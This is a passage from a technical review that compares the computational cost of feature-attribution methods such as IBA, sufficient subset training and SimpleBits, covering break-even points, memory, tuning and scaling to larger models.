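IBA allows a direct comparison between fitting a mask for each input and training a network to predict masks. A fitted mask takes 10 steps on 10 noisy copies, so 100 samples pass through the classifier for each heatmap. Schulz and colleagues trained the readout network for 20 epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images:

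20 × 1.28 million = 25.6 million training samples

25.6 million / 100 = 256,000 inputs

The readout network therefore starts to save computation after about 256,000 heatmaps. An appendix to the same paper gives 10 epochs instead of 20, which would halve that number to about 128,000.

In ordinary training, Bassan and colleagues' ResNet-50 processed about 740 images per second on an A100. At that speed, 100 samples would take about 0.13 seconds and 25.6 million would take about nine and a half hours. Someone who wants to explain a few thousand images has little reason to train the readout network.

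The calculation favours the readout network by putting the break-even point too low. Training that network takes two passes per sample, one without noise to collect the activations and one with noise to compute the loss. Fitting a mask can also take less compute, because the output of the layers before the bottleneck doesn't change between steps and can be reused.

The readout network's heatmaps also did worse on the bounding-box test. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the fitted mask, so the readout network is mainly useful for someone who needs very many heatmaps or needs one immediately.

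Sufficient subset training makes up for its extra training time much sooner because the searches it replaces are slow. On ImageNet, it took about 213,000 seconds longer than ordinary training. If the searches ran on similar hardware, SIS could process about 800 images in that time, and Anchors about 1,800. On CIFAR-10, the extra 2,682 seconds would be enough for only 14 images with SIS, but about 3,400 with Anchors. This comparison only makes sense for someone who can replace the classifier.

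### Memory

Freezing a classifier saves only some of the memory needed for training, because the gradient still has to pass through every layer of the classifier to reach a compressor placed in front of it. Backpropagating through each nonlinear step requires information from the forward pass, such as which activations were positive or which value a pooling layer kept. The memory this takes grows with network depth, image size and batch size.

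Freezing the network does save the memory needed to update its parameters. Adam, a common training algorithm, needs a gradient and two running averages for each parameter. Stored as four-byte numbers, these take 12 gigabytes for a network with a billion parameters.

The compute required also depends on where the compressor sits. IBA adds noise at an internal layer, so backpropagation from the output can stop there. A mask on the pixels or an autoencoder needs gradients through the entire classifier. L2X needs no gradients through the classifier because it learns from the output probabilities alone, and backward selection doesn't use gradients at all.

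### Tuning and repeated runs

The trade-off weight is usually the setting that takes the most compute to choose. Trying another weight means repeating a short optimisation for a mask fitted to one image, or a full training run for a trained compressor. Every point on SimpleBits' curves of accuracy against bits comes from a separate joint training run, and Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the simplified images. Trying different weights takes less compute with the distributed information bottleneck because it raises the penalty gradually during a single run.

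Bassan and colleagues reduced the tuning by fixing the weight on faithfulness and the threshold for keeping a pixel. For images, they still searched over six learning rates and seven weights on subset size, a total of 42 combinations. If every combination ran as long as the final one, the search on ImageNet would take 140 days on one A100. Counting the whole search would raise the break-even point against SIS from about 800 images to about 44,000.

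IBA has more settings, but they take less compute to test. Schulz and colleagues list ranges for the learning rate, the trade-off weight, the number of steps, the number of noisy copies and the amount of smoothing, which give 3,024 combinations. Testing one only requires fitting masks to a sample of images. The readout network has 12 combinations of learning rate and trade-off weight, but each needs its own training run.

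Retraining the classifier creates more work, because a compressor that learned from the old parameters may no longer fit. VGG's poor accuracy on copies made for ResNet shows how badly a compressor can transfer between networks. Palacio and colleagues' shared autoencoder reduces this work, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. A team that updates its classifier every week may therefore prefer to fit a separate mask to each input, even if it explains many inputs.

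Evaluation can also take a lot of compute. For their remove-and-retrain test, Zhang and colleagues made nine altered datasets for each attribution method, with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed, and trained a new classifier on each for 30 epochs. They ran the test only on CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

### Training runs that fail

Some runs produce nothing useful. Palacio and colleagues tried pretraining their autoencoder on ImageNet for 72 epochs instead of on the Flickr photographs. It processed about as many images in total, but its error fluctuated and ended up higher. Schirrmeister and colleagues had to adjust the loss of SimpleBits to stabilise joint training.

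Sufficient subset training can fail without an obvious warning. On CIFAR-10, Bassan and colleagues also tried random filler drawn from the full range of pixel values. The network kept 50.75% of the pixels, and only 15.95% of its subsets preserved the label, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten labels. With a fixed filler, it kept 50.8% of the pixels, but 89.77% of its subsets preserved the label. As with the film reviews, a size close to half suggests that the network never learned which parts to keep, even when faithfulness is high.

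The robust rule gave much smaller subsets on CIFAR-10 with similar faithfulness, but the attack it requires can make it harder for training to converge. The removal rule that needs the least compute may therefore not work well enough.

### Larger models

The largest networks for which Bassan and colleagues report running times are ResNet-50 and BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. Many current language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. The reported times can't be applied directly to these models, but the number of passes gives some idea of how the computation grows.

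Backward selection becomes impractical first, because the number of evaluations grows with the square of the input length. A document of 10,000 tokens would need about 50 million passes through the model. Fitting a mask as in IBA would still take 100 samples over 10 steps at any length, although each pass would take more compute. Ten steps may not be enough for such a model, since Schulz and colleagues chose that number for ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

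Memory may be the tighter limit. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold. Backpropagation needs additional memory for intermediate results. People who can only query a model through a company's interface usually can't compute gradients, so they are limited to searches and methods such as L2X that learn from the model's outputs. Joint training requires access to the parameters and at least twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

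Some recent methods need less computation per input. Sufficient subset training and the U-Net that masks images with noise give an explanation in a single pass once training is complete. The noise-free alternative to M2IB doesn't train a mask. The experiments with these three methods used ResNets, BERT, CLIP and similar networks, so they don't show how much computation the methods would save on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.
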